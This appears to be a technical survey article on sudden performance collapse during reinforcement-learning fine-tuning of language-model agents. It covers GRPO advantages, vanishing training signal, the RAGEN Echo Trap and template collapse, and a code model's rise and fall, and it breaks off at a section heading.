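# Sudden performance collapse in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language-model agents

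## How agents are trained by reinforcement learning, and what counts as a collapse

A language-model agent is a large language model that works on a task over several turns. In each turn it issues a command or calls a tool and reads the result, and it continues until it has finished or run out of turns. Developers commonly train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some of these training runs undergo what researchers call a collapse. The agent improves for a long stretch and then loses most of its ability within a few updates, although nobody has changed the learning rate, the data or any other setting.

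Collapses waste computing time and are hard to explain. By the time anyone notices the score falling, the model, the data it generates and most of the internal measurements have changed together, so it is difficult to tell which changed first.

### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. One complete attempt at a task is a rollout, or trajectory, and a saved copy of the weights is a checkpoint. In *Agentic RL*, Wolfe describes training as two alternating operations. First, the current policy attempts a batch of tasks, usually several times each, and a checker scores every rollout, for instance by running unit tests on code. Then the training software uses the rollouts and scores to update the weights, and the updated policy generates the next batch of rollouts.

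For a maths question, the rollout is a single stretch of text. An agent's rollout mixes the model's text with the results of its tool calls, and the agent also acts on things outside the text, such as files or a database. Each attempt therefore needs its own isolated copy of the environment. Wolfe quotes one team that launched 512 software containers in parallel at every iteration and eventually crashed the program that managed them. So an agent's score also depends on infrastructure that can fail for reasons unrelated to the model.

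The update rule is nearly the same for single-turn and agent training. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) treats agent training as the single-turn rule applied to a longer trajectory. Experiments on maths or single-answer coding, which are cheaper and easier to control, can therefore provide some evidence about agents, though they leave out the environment.

In this loop, the policy generates its own training data, whereas in ordinary supervised fine-tuning the model imitates a fixed set of examples. A model that gets slightly worse during supervised training still receives good examples at the next step. In reinforcement learning, if one update makes an agent a little more likely to write tool calls that the environment cannot parse, the next batch will contain more broken calls and fewer rollouts that got far enough to be useful for training.

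The loop normally corrects this by itself, because broken attempts score worse than working attempts at the same task and the next update makes the broken ones less likely. This correction fails if the checker does not penalise the fault, or if the computed update is wrong (for example because the generation software and the training software assign different probabilities to the same text). It also fails once successes are so rare that failed attempts have no successful ones to be compared with. In any of these cases, a small fault can become self-reinforcing.

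### From a score to an update

Methods of this family estimate the direction in which to move the weights from the policy's own attempts. Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022), in *Cliff Diving*, give the general form:

∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Aₜ ]

J is the expected reward. π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the token it chose, aₜ, in the context sₜ, and ∇ log π is the direction in weight space that makes that token more probable. The advantage Aₜ measures how much better or worse the outcome was than some baseline. A positive advantage raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it. REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods, gives every token in a rollout the same weight, the final score minus a baseline. A successful rollout of ten thousand tokens therefore reinforces its mistakes along with its good moves, and only averaging over many rollouts separates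 the two.

Most of the runs in the literature on agents use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on failed training runs, traces it to the DeepSeekMath paper, whose authors wanted to save the cost of a critic, a second network that estimates the baseline. GRPO takes its baseline from the other attempts at the same task. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets it out for agents, the policy produces a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, and rollout i receives the advantage

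Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

If an agent succeeds once in eight attempts at a task, with success scored 1 and failure 0, the mean score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The success gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. With four successes and four failures, the advantages are +1 and −1. A rare success therefore has a large effect on the weights. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) expresses the advantage of a success as the square root of the ratio of failures to successes. This large effect is useful if the success was deserved, but less so if the agent was lucky.

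Two brakes limit how far the policy moves. Clipping works on the importance ratio ρ, the probability of the sampled text under the policy now being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. Each rollout contributes

min( ρᵢ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ )

where ε is often 0.2. Once a good rollout has become 20% more likely, the update gains nothing from pushing it further. The brake is lopsided, however. If a bad rollout has become much more likely than when the policy sampled it, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the push against it grows with the ratio. An error in the ratio can therefore still produce a very large update.

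Clipping also has a short memory. It compares the policy with its predecessor of a moment ago, so many small permitted steps can add up to a long journey. The second brake compares it with a fixed reference model π₀, usually the model from before reinforcement learning:

objective = average clipped contribution − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Some teams set β very low or drop the KL term.

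Earlier experiments on games and simulated robots suggest why step size matters. Sullivan and colleagues evaluated policies at points along the computed gradient direction and found that reward sometimes held steady or rose for a short distance, then dropped sharply. A2C, which has no clipping, often stepped into these drops, while PPO, the clipped method from which GRPO descends, mostly avoided them. None of the policies were language models, so the result only makes it plausible that a single ordinary-looking step can ruin a language model's performance.

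Engineers watch two quantities besides the score. One is entropy, the spread of the policy's token probabilities, calculated as −Σ π log π over the possible next tokens. Low entropy means near-deterministic output. Some fall is expected as the model learns what works, but a policy with almost no entropy produces eight nearly identical attempts at a task, which leaves nothing to compare. Entropy can also shoot up, and the output then loses its structure. Verma, in a guide to symptoms, recommends also checking the spread of rewards and the length of rollouts when entropy falls and then shoots up.

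The other quantity is the gradient norm, the size of the computed update before the learning rate scales it. A sudden spike means that some part of the batch is producing an unusually large gradient. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives a clear example from single-answer question answering. In one run of a small Gemma 4 model, the training accuracy and the formatting reward both fell to zero, and the gradient norm spiked. Seeing a spike and a collapse in the same plot isn't enough to tell which caused the other, and much of the literature is concerned with the order in which such events occur.

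### When the signal runs out

GRPO has a weakness that bears directly on whether a fallen policy can get up again. If all eight attempts at a task fail, every reward equals the group mean and every advantage is zero. The same is true if all eight succeed. Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, work out how often this happens with pass-or-fail rewards. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then all G succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, which leaves

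share of groups with a signal = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Success rate p | Share with a signal, G = 8 | Share with a signal, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| 0.25 | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.10 | 57.0% | 81.5% |
| 0.05 | 33.7% | 56.0% |
| 0.02 | 14.9% | 27.6% |
| 0.002 | 1.6% | 3.2% |

In a batch of 64 tasks with eight attempts each, a policy that succeeds on 50% of attempts produces about 63 usable groups. At a 2% success rate it produces nine or ten, and at 0.2% about one. At 2%, more than 90% of the usable groups contain exactly one success, so the direction of the whole update depends on a few individual rollouts. A policy whose success rate falls far enough therefore loses most of the training signal it needs to recover, whatever caused the fall.

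The formula overestimates the share of groups with both successes and failures in real task sets, because tasks differ in difficulty. If a policy always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half, its average success rate is 50% but it receives no signal. In a healthy GRPO run on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Ellison and colleagues found that only 45.8% of groups contained both outcomes. A run can therefore have too little signal well before its average score looks alarming.

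Several remedies exist, but each becomes less effective as p approaches zero. Larger groups help, as the table shows, but require proportionally more rollouts. Dynamic sampling discards a group whose rewards are all the same and draws another. Ellison and colleagues allowed up to four redraws per task, which at a success rate of 2% would produce a usable group only about 55% of the time. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes replacing the group mean with a fixed reference point, so that every failure scores −1 and a group of eight failures still makes the policy less likely to repeat what it did. In expectation, this raises the chance of at least one success. But the size of the effect depends on how much the success rate changes with the weights, and it changes very little for a policy that almost never succeeds.

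Some labs do not use group comparison. Wolfe reports that the GLM-5.2 team went back to PPO with a critic because their long tasks broke into varying numbers of pieces, which could not be sensibly compared within a group. A critic's baseline does not depend on the other attempts, but the critic still has to learn it from rewards, which a failing policy rarely receives.

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that the weights can still change when the advantages are zero, because the KL term usually remains and produces its own update. *LEGO-RL* (2026) gives an example from a coding agent. Over 29 logged steps, the average training reward fell from 0.351 in the first five steps to 0.050 in the last five. By the end, nearly every group contained only failed attempts, the advantages had reached zero at two of the last three steps, and the KL term had grown to 150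 times its initial level and dominated the update. The KL term pulls the model toward the reference model, which might help, but it carries no information about which attempts at the task were better.

### What counts as a collapse

In a peak-then-cliff collapse, the task metric climbs for a long time, then drops by a large amount within a short window and stays down, although no setting has changed. The metric should measure success on the task itself, preferably on held-out tasks, because the training reward can be misleading. Verma describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

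Several less dramatic patterns can look like a collapse on a chart. A run on a plateau has stopped improving but keeps its earlier gains. A slow decline may end at the same low score as a collapse, but it passes through many intermediate checkpoints, so looking for one bad update is probably the wrong approach. Some runs never improve, often because the tasks are too hard for the policy. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) uses "cliff" for a task that the policy fails in all G of its attempts, rather than for a sudden drop in performance during a run. A run made up mostly of such tasks never reaches a high score from which it could collapse.

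The distinction affects how training should be adjusted. In *SUN* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model supervises the training of controllers for robot arms. Its instructions count a run as collapsed only if the latest success rate is at least 50% below the earlier peak. After a collapse, the supervisor gives the learned corrections less influence or introduces them more slowly. For a run with low success and no earlier peak, the instructions advise allowing somewhat more correction.

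The same pipeline stops training early when success drops below a set fraction of its best value and restarts with new settings. This saves computing time, but nobody finds out whether the stopped run would have recovered.

*Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (Yardımcı and Çoğurcu, September 2026) studies a robot policy on seven household tasks and calls a task collapsed when its success rate drops below half of what it was before reinforcement learning began. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studies language-model agents and uses an absolute threshold, dating the start of a collapse to the first evaluation at which success is at or below 6.5% and does not later recover.

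These criteria can disagree about the same curve. An agent that starts at 20%, climbs to 80% and falls to 35% has collapsed by the peak rule, because it lost more than half of its best score. But it is still above its starting score and far above the absolute floor. If it falls to 8% instead, it has collapsed relative to both its peak and its starting score, but it is still above the absolute floor. The peak rule best suits peak-then-cliff failures, where the puzzle is why the run lost something it had already learned. The absolute floor is better for identifying policies that have probably lost their training signal.

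None of the three rules specifies how fast performance must fall. Sullivan and colleagues had a related problem with their reward plots, where a suitable choice of scale can make almost any peak look like a cliff. The scale of the time axis has the same effect on a training chart, so a decline over fifty updates looks vertical in a plot of two thousand. It helps to report how many updates the climb and the fall each took, and how often the policy was evaluated during that time. If the team evaluates it only every fifty updates, a sudden drop and a fairly steep decline produce the same two points on the chart.

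A definition of collapse must also specify how long the fall has to last, and Yardımcı and Çoğurcu show that this choice changes the count. In one of their runs, four of seven tasks fell below their threshold on the average of the last five evaluations, seven on the last evaluation alone, six on any two consecutive evaluations, and seven on any single evaluation. In another run, a task with a threshold of 20% scored 5 successes out of 30, then 10, then 5 again, so it counts as collapsed at the last evaluation but not as a sustained collapse. No method in the study improved on the starting policy, so these are losses of existing skill rather than sharp falls after a peak, but the same counting problem applies to both.

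The study also measured how much the score varies when the same weights are evaluated repeatedly. It evaluated one checkpoint four times, with 210 attempts each time, changing only the evaluation's random seed. The success rates were 60.5%, 62.9%, 56.2% and 54.8%, a spread of about eight percentage points and a standard deviation of 3.75 points. A second set of four evaluations had a standard deviation of 1.47 points, so the amount of noise varies from case to case.

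Measuring a fall from the peak score exaggerates it, because the highest of many noisy readings is probably too high. Later readings will tend to be lower even if the policy has not changed. With ten evaluations of an unchanging policy and a noise level of 3.75 points, the highest reading will be on average almost six points above the true value, so noise alone can explain a fall of that size. It cannot explain a fall from 80% to 5%, which is one reason to study the extreme cases first.

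### Where the fault sits, and what put it there

Once a fall in score is confirmed as real, two questions remain, and published accounts often conflate them. The first is whether the fault is in the trained weights. The score may instead have dropped because containers failed to start, a search server returned nothing, the checker broke, or the evaluation conditions changed. In principle, one can test this by running checkpoints from before and after the fall under the same conditions, in an environment known to work. If the later checkpoint still fails, the fault is policy-internal. If it performs normally, the weights are fine, and the next step is to check the environment, the checker and the evaluation setup.

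A fault in the policy can have a cause outside it. Suppose a search server returns empty pages for twenty updates. Episodes in which the agent searches properly now fail, while those in which it guesses an answer sometimes succeed, so the updates make searching less likely. By the time the server recovers, the policy has stopped using it. Rerunning the checkpoint would correctly locate the fault in the weights, but would not show that the outage caused it. Nor does a known outage during training prove that the outage caused the drop in performance.

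Ordinary logs from the coding run in *LEGO-RL* were enough to rule out two explanations for its collapse, but not to establish the cause. Held-out reward fell from 0.230 to 0.014 along with training reward, so the drop was not an artefact of the training metric. Failures to set up the environment never exceeded 1.6% of rollouts in the later steps and appeared more than ten steps after the collapse, so they cannot explain it. Agreement between the rollout and training sides of the system fell from 0.995 to 0.851, but the evidence could not show whether this contributed to the collapse or only reflected a policy that had already moved far from its reference.

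To test what causes a collapse, researchers have to change the suspected factor and run the training again, but the result can also differ by chance. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* describes a Gemma 4 run that fell to zero. When the researchers repeated the run with the same model and data seeds, it did not collapse. If they had also changed a setting, that change would have appeared to prevent the collapse.

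## Game-playing agents: repetitive reasoning and the signals that moved before the drop

Small games are convenient for studying collapse. The environment is a short program that rarely fails, so a fall in score probably comes from the policy, and a run takes little enough compute to repeat with one part changed. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on three such games and a simulated online shop. They recorded which measurements moved before the score fell and based a remedy on one of them.

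### The games and the runs

The simplest game is a bandit, a choice between two options called arms. One arm, Phoenix, always gives a reward of 0.15. The other, Dragon, gives 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing, so its average reward is higher, at 0.25. The episode ends after one choice, so this is a single-turn task. In Sokoban, the agent pushes a box across a small grid onto a target. It cannot pull, so one bad push can leave the puzzle unsolvable. Solving the puzzle earns 10 points, a box on its target earns 1, and each action subtracts 0.1. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a grid of slippery tiles without falling into a hole. A move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time, and the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. In WebShop, the agent searches a simulated shop for a product that matches a request and buys it.

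The team trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on the games and a 3-billion-parameter version on WebShop. In each iteration, the model made 16 attempts at each of eight starting positions. The training software split these 128 attempts into batches of 32, which gives four weight updates per iteration. The game runs lasted up to 200 iterations and the WebShop runs 100. The step numbers below count iterations.

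Under both PPO and GRPO, the bandit and Sokoban agents improved early and then collapsed. PPO, which has a critic, reached higher scores and collapsed later. On Frozen Lake, GRPO was more stable. Wang and colleagues suggest that slippery tiles make it too hard for the critic to estimate the value of positions, because similar-looking positions lead to very different outcomes, and that the critic's errors then feed into the updates. The WebShop agent did not collapse under either algorithm.

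The bandit agent also collapsed, even though it acts only once per episode, so collapse doesn't require multiple turns. The paper nevertheless presents these failures as a problem of multi-turn training.

### What moved first

The most useful measurement was the reward spread, the standard deviation of the rewards across attempts at the same starting position.

| Game | Reward spread (PPO) | Mean reward (PPO) | Gradient norm |
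|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | falls sharply at step 40 | collapses at step 90 | spikes at step 90 |
| Bandit | lowest near step 70 | peaks at step 120 | spikes at step 170 |
| Sokoban | collapses near step 10 | collapses near step 10 | spikes at step 110 |

In Frozen Lake, an engineer watching the spread in rewards would have had about 50 iterations' warning of the drop. With pass-or-fail rewards, the spread at one starting position is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the agent's success rate from that position. The spread can therefore fall to zero while the average score stays steady, if the agent comes to solve some positions every time and never solves the others.

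The bandit result is harder to interpret. A model that always picks Phoenix has a spread of zero, since Phoenix always gives the same reward, while one that always picks Dragon has a spread of 0.43. Wang and colleagues describe the model as settling first on Phoenix, the steady arm, and later moving to Dragon, the risky one. The low point in spread near step 70 may therefore mark the period when the model preferred Phoenix, and the rise in reward up to step 120 may mark its discovery that Dragon was better. If so, the low spread was a stage of successful learning and had little to do with the later collapse. In Sokoban the spread fell together with the mean, so it provided no early warning.

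Entropy gave a less consistent signal. It declined steadily in the stable GRPO run on Frozen Lake, but rose quickly or moved erratically in the GRPO runs on the bandit and Sokoban as the reasoning deteriorated. *RAGEN*'s introduction nevertheless lists a drop in entropy as a sign of the failure, and the survey *Deep Research* (2025) repeats this, describing a loop in which reward spread and entropy both fall sharply. An alarm set only for low entropy would have missed the runs in which entropy rose, so a departure from steady decline is a better warning than any fixed level.

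The gradient norm spiked only as the reward collapsed in Frozen Lake, and 50 steps after the reward had peaked in the bandit. Wang and colleagues treat the spike as the point of no return. They reason that the policy has by then reached a region where a small change in the weights can change the loss drastically, so further updates are more likely to damage the policy than repair it. The evidence for this is the timing of the spikes. A direct test would resume training from checkpoints saved before and after a spike, with a lower learning rate or a cleaner batch, and see which recover.

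### The Echo Trap

Early in the bandit run, the model gave varied arguments about what the names Dragon and Phoenix might imply. By step 150, it gave nearly identical answers like "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon", with no justification. Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap, in which the policy trains on its own outputs and increasingly repeats the reasoning that earned reward before.

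Reasoning that contributed nothing to a success can also spread this way. In one Sokoban example, the agent misdescribed the board and lost 0.3 points in each of its first two turns, then pushed the box onto the target in the third and earned a positive reward. The update makes both the mistaken descriptions and the winning push more likely. As favoured phrases fill the next batches, alternatives become rare, and the algorithm has fewer chances to reinforce better ones.

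This account explains why reasoning narrows, but it does not establish that the narrowing causes the fall in score. Dragon is the correct choice in the bandit, so a model that always picks it with the same sentence can still do the task. Shorter reasoning does not necessarily hurt performance either. In Sokoban, the average reasoning shrank from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 steps, but agents trained without any reasoning scored 20.7%, almost as high as the 21.5% for those trained with it. Repetition is probably dangerous because it leaves the policy with few alternatives if a later update damages the one behaviour it still has.

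### StarPO-S and what each part bought

StarPO-S, the stabilised version of the StarPO training method, mainly adds a filter. After each round of attempts, it ranks the starting positions by reward spread and trains only on those with the widest spread. In Frozen Lake with PPO, the unfiltered run was stable until about step 100. Keeping 75% of the rollouts extended this to step 140, and keeping half prevented the collapse for the whole run. The default setting keeps only 25%. GRPO runs benefited less from filtering.

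Filtering out groups with identical rewards may help PPO more than GRPO because in PPO it also removes updates caused by the critic's errors. GRPO gives every attempt in such a group an advantage of zero, so discarding the group removes only the KL and entropy terms. PPO subtracts the critic's estimate from the reward, so if that estimate is wrong, all 16 attempts receive advantages that reflect the error.

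However, filtering also reduces the number of weight updates, which could delay a collapse. The unfiltered run makes four updates per iteration, or about 400 by iteration 100. If the batch size stays at 32, keeping 75% of the rollouts gives three updates per iteration, so a collapse at iteration 140 comes after about 420 updates. Keeping half gives two per iteration, so a run of 200 iterations ends after about 400. The filtered runs may have reached the same point of collapse later, or ended just before it.

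The second part of StarPO-S is a critic. The evidence for including it comes from comparing PPO with GRPO, where the critic delayed collapse on the bandit and Sokoban but seemed to speed it up on Frozen Lake.

The third part loosens the limits on each update. Decoupled clipping raises the upper clipping margin from 20% to 28% and leaves the lower one at 20%, so the policy can learn more from a good rollout. StarPO-S also drops the KL penalty. In PPO runs, each of these changes raised the peak success rate and delayed the collapse. This is surprising because both changes let the policy move further, and Wang and colleagues attribute it to greater freedom to explore.

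StarPO-S made training more stable, but it did not make the agents good at the games. They reached 20.3% on Sokoban and 21.8% on Frozen Lake. Supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 solutions found by a search program reached 74.6% on Sokoban and 23% on Frozen Lake.

### Reasoning that ignores the input

A year later, *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) described template collapse, a failure that entropy cannot detect because the agent's wording still varies even though its reasoning no longer depends on the puzzle. For example, an agent may have a dozen ways of writing that it will move the box toward the target, and use them interchangeably on every board.

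Their definition splits the variety of the model's reasoning into two parts. If X is the input and Z the reasoning,

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z) is the total variety of reasoning across all inputs. H(Z | X) is the variety that remains when the input is fixed, which is roughly what engineers track as entropy. I(X; Z), the mutual information, measures how much can be learned about the input from the reasoning. In template collapse, H(Z | X) stays high while I(X; Z) falls toward zero. The repetitive answers of the Echo Trap are closer to the case where both quantities are low.

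Nobody can compute the mutual information of long texts exactly, so the team estimates it from the training batch. Suppose a batch contains P inputs. For each piece of reasoning, the software computes its probability given its own input and given each of the other inputs. The estimate is the average of

(1 / length) · [ log p(Z | own input) − log( mean of p(Z | Xⱼ) over all P inputs ) ]

If a piece of reasoning is equally probable under every input, the two terms are equal and the result is zero. A simpler version, retrieval accuracy, is the share of reasoning texts that are most probable under their own input. With eight inputs, pure boilerplate would score 12.5%, which is chance. Neither version needs a second model.

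Most of the experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. In unfiltered runs, mutual information fell well before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different entropy bonuses, KL penalties and filter settings, the best version of the mutual-information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, against −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. Mutual information is therefore a better guide than entropy, but the correlation is moderate and many runs will not fit the pattern.

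### Signal, noise and the filter

*RAGEN-2* explains template collapse by comparing two parts of each update. One part comes from the rewards, and for an input x the paper proves a limit on its size:

‖task gradient‖ ≤ √Var(R | x) · √E‖s‖²

Var(R | x) is the variance of the rewards across attempts at x, which is the square of the reward spread, and s is the direction in weight space that makes a given attempt more probable. When all attempts earn nearly the same reward, the task gradient must be small. The rest of the gradient comes from the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, which do not depend on reward. Wang and colleagues sorted inputs into six groups by reward variance and measured both parts. The task gradient grew with the variance, while the other part stayed about the same size. So on low-variance inputs, most of the update comes from terms that carry no information about the task.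 They argue that these terms gradually erase the differences between the model's responses to different inputs.

The argument is more convincing for the entropy bonus than for the KL penalty. An entropy bonus rewards varied wording whether or not the reasoning depends on the input. The KL penalty is smallest when the policy matches its reference model, whose reasoning does depend on the input, and an appendix to the paper proves that a policy close enough to the reference keeps a similar level of mutual information. Verma's account has the same problem. It describes models that collapse to a single repeated string when the rewards in every group are equal and only the KL penalty remains. An exactly computed KL penalty would pull such a model back toward the reference, so something else probably contributes, such as error in estimating the penalty from a few samples.

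GRPO has an additional problem when rewards vary little, because dividing by their standard deviation magnifies small differences. Suppose 16 attempts at a Sokoban puzzle all fail, but one uses one action fewer than the rest and so earns 0.1 more reward. After the division, its advantage is +3.87, the same as a single success would receive among 15 equal failures.

*RAGEN-2* again addresses the problem by filtering inputs by reward variance, but with a flexible cut-off. The software ranks the inputs by variance and selects from the top down until the selected inputs account for a set share of the total, usually 90%. On Sokoban this kept 3.2 of the eight inputs on average. With PPO, the peak success rate rose from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on a much less slippery version of Frozen Lake. Results hardly changed on two maths tasks where the model already scored above 90%.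 With GRPO, the success rate rose by 9 points on Sokoban and fell by 3 on Frozen Lake.

These figures compare peaks, so they measure how well the agents learned, not whether they later collapsed. In a controlled test of learning, the team trained four Sokoban agents on equal amounts of data, each from a different quarter of the inputs ranked by variance. The agents reached 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%, from the highest-variance quarter to the lowest.

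The filter works poorly if all inputs have similar variances, because it then discards data almost at random. This happened in a GRPO experiment on Frozen Lake, where filtering lowered performance by 5 points. The filter also stops helping when the environment is very random, since much of the variance then reflects luck. In tests on Frozen Lake, the benefit had disappeared by the time 80% of moves were random.

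### Does template collapse come before a cliff?

A set of Sokoban runs in an appendix to *RAGEN-2* makes it less clear that template collapse is the first stage of a sudden performance drop, though the early fall in mutual information suggests it is. The appendix counts a run as collapsed if its success rate ever fell below 1%, and gives the retrieval accuracy at the step where success peaked.

| Inputs kept for training | Peak success | Retrieval accuracy at peak | Collapsed |
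|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17% | 0.54 | yes |
| Highest variance, up to 90% of the total | 38% | 0.84 | no |
| Variance at least a fifth of the batch maximum | 45% | 0.36 | no |
| Half with the highest variance | 44% | 0.89 | no |
| Half with the lowest variance | 29% | 0.47 | no |
| Ranked by response length | 16% | 0.91 | yes |

The run with the highest retrieval accuracy collapsed, while the run with the lowest had the best peak and stayed stable. Accuracy was measured at the peak, so it may still have fallen shortly before the collapse in the failed runs. But accuracy at the peak is clearly not a reliable predictor of collapse. In another Sokoban experiment, training on only the best and worst attempts at each puzzle raised success from 12.9% to 16.8% while the mutual information estimate fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

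Template collapse is therefore better understood as a separate, less visible failure that sometimes precedes a sudden drop in performance. An agent can write generic reasoning and still choose the right actions, and it can lose the ability to act while its reasoning remains specific to each puzzle.

The table also bears on the earlier doubt about filtering, because the run trained on the lowest-variance half avoided collapse and beat the unfiltered run. According to the signal-to-noise account, training on that half should have been harmful. Training on less of each batch may help prevent collapse, regardless of which part the software discards. These comparisons are noisy, though. Two Sokoban experiments with the same model size and the same 90% setting reached peaks of 23.6% and 38%, so a difference of a few points is weak evidence.

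Training ended if the reward variance stayed below 10% of its initial level for five iterations in a row, or if success stayed below 1% for five evaluations. This rule limits the evidence about recovery, because it would have ended any run that might have recovered after a long period of low variance.

### Beyond small games

Training stayed stable on WebShop, the most realistic task in *RAGEN*, but this is weak evidence that collapse is limited to toy problems. The WebShop runs ended at step 100, which may have been too early to see a collapse. Frozen Lake collapsed at step 90, and the bandit's reward was still rising at step 100. The WebShop agent also started with a high success rate and kept a wide reward spread, which gave it a stronger training signal than agents had in the games.

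The Sokoban and Frozen Lake agents, by contrast, had success rates near 20%, so they could not fall as far as an agent that starts at 80%. A fall to zero would still be unmistakable, because a 20% success rate on 256 test positions has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Larger models that were not trained on these games did about as well, with GPT-4o scoring 27.7% on Sokoban and 26.6% on Frozen Lake.

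Some evidence suggests similar trouble in larger systems. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a language model to predict how an environment would respond to an agent's actions. When it split each trajectory into several training samples that shared a long opening, training collapsed quickly, which the paper relates to the Echo Trap. Because the model simulates environments rather than acting in them, the case supports the general idea of a narrowing loop more than any specific claim about agents.

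Reward spread is also harder to interpret when the reward has several components. *EvoTrainer* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to repair software, with small bonuses for searching before editing and for testing afterwards. When both bonuses were worth 0.1, many rollouts that behaved differently earned the same total reward, so the spread within groups shrank. Raising the testing bonus to 0.15 reduced these ties.

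A high spread can also be misleading. Verma warns that when a developer adds several rewards together, training tends to follow whichever component varies most. A filter based on total variance could then favour inputs where a side bonus varies but the main-task reward does not. Verma recommends recording each component's spread separately, which would expose this problem.

Some collapses show up more clearly in the agent's behavior than in its reward statistics. In *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to answer questions by querying a database of facts. Between steps 250 and 300, its exact-match accuracy fell from 39.5% to zero, and the collapse recurred across four random seeds. Over the same 50 steps, the average number of tool calls per question dropped from three to one. Sun and Kazakov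 distinguish this drop from the entropy and reward-variance signals in the *RAGEN* papers. An engineer can measure it by counting tool calls.

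## A code-writing model that rose to 81% and fell to near zero

*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) describes a much longer fall than those in the small games and measures its shape over several seeds. The model reads a competitive-programming problem and writes one program, so it is not a multi-turn agent. A grader runs the program against a set of tests and marks it pass or fail.

Lin, a researcher at Meta, trained the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-2.5 with the plainest form of REINFORCE, which uses the raw pass-or-fail score without subtracting a baseline. The scores below are pass@1, the share of single attempts that pass every test.

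### One run of 200 steps

The sharpest reversal was in a single run of the 7-billion-parameter model, whose score rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps and fell to near zero by step 200, with no change to the data or the objective.

To see how much the choice of checkpoint matters, Lin restarted training for 20 steps from three points in this run.

| Restarted from | First score | Last score | Average over the 20 steps |
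|---|---|---|---|
| Step 50, at the peak | 63% | 81% | 27% |
| Step 100, during the decline | 31% | 77% | 31% |
| Step 150, after the collapse | 41% | 0% | 24% |

Lin concludes from the last scores that the collapsed model could not recover. But the average scores are nearly equal, and the collapsed checkpoint's first score was higher than the original run's 25%.

The way Lin measured the score probably explains the disagreement. At each step, the score is the share of 16 attempts that succeed on one randomly chosen problem. The same weights can score 100% on an easy problem and 0% on a hard one, so the first or last score alone is weak evidence of the model's ability. Lin uses five-step rolling averages to judge trends, and a long stretch near zero would be hard to explain by chance. But the restarts do not show that the fault was in the weights. Showing that would require testing the checkpoints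 from steps 50 and 150 on the same large set of problems.

### Ten short campaigns in a row

The main experiments use chains of ten training runs, called campaigns. Each campaign lasts up to 20 steps and starts from a checkpoint of the previous one. With plain REINFORCE and five seeds per model size, the larger model ended the chains at an average of 11.8% and the smaller at 4.9%.

Within a campaign, the larger model's score peaked at 34.3% and ended at 16.6% on average. It fell more than 20 points from its peak in 36% of campaigns, more than 30 points in 11%, and more than 50 points in none. Lin acknowledges that the short campaigns do not reproduce the collapse in the 200-step run. The drop that recurs across seeds is much smaller.

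Lin describes its abruptness with three measures:

- The phase-transition score is the largest one-step drop divided by the total drop from peak to end. A value of 1 means a single cliff, and a value near 0 means a gradual decline. The average was 0.78, with a 95% interval of 0.71 to 0.85.
- The onset is the first step after the peak at which the score is below 30% of the peak. The average was step 16.7 of a nominal 20.
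- The latency is the number of steps left in the campaign after the onset. The average was zero.

Lin concludes that the collapse arrives as a cliff at the very end of a campaign, which leaves no time to react.

The first measure cannot distinguish a sudden collapse from noise. Suppose a policy does not change and its readings happen to be 35%, 15%, 30%, 12% and 17%. The drop from peak to end is 18 points and the largest single drop is 20, so the phase-transition score is 1.1.

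The onset figure has a different problem, which is that it closely matches the length of the campaigns. The plain REINFORCE chains used 165 steps for ten campaigns, or 16.5 each. In another set of chains, the campaigns averaged 14.1 steps and the onset was 13.7. Only 2.6 campaigns in ten ended below 30% of their peak, yet Lin reports an onset for 47 of the 50 campaigns. Most of those 47 were therefore not below that threshold at their last step, and the analysis probably recorded the final step as the onset by default, which would make the zero latency an artefact.

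Noise could even produce the whole 17-point gap without a collapse. If an unchanging policy succeeds on 16.6% of attempts and is scored on 16 attempts at each of 16 or 17 steps, its highest score will average about 34%, almost exactly the peak that Lin measured. The match may be a coincidence. Many of the published chain scores are not multiples of one sixteenth, so they must involve some averaging, which reduces noise, while differences in difficulty between problems add to it.

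### Is it over-optimization?

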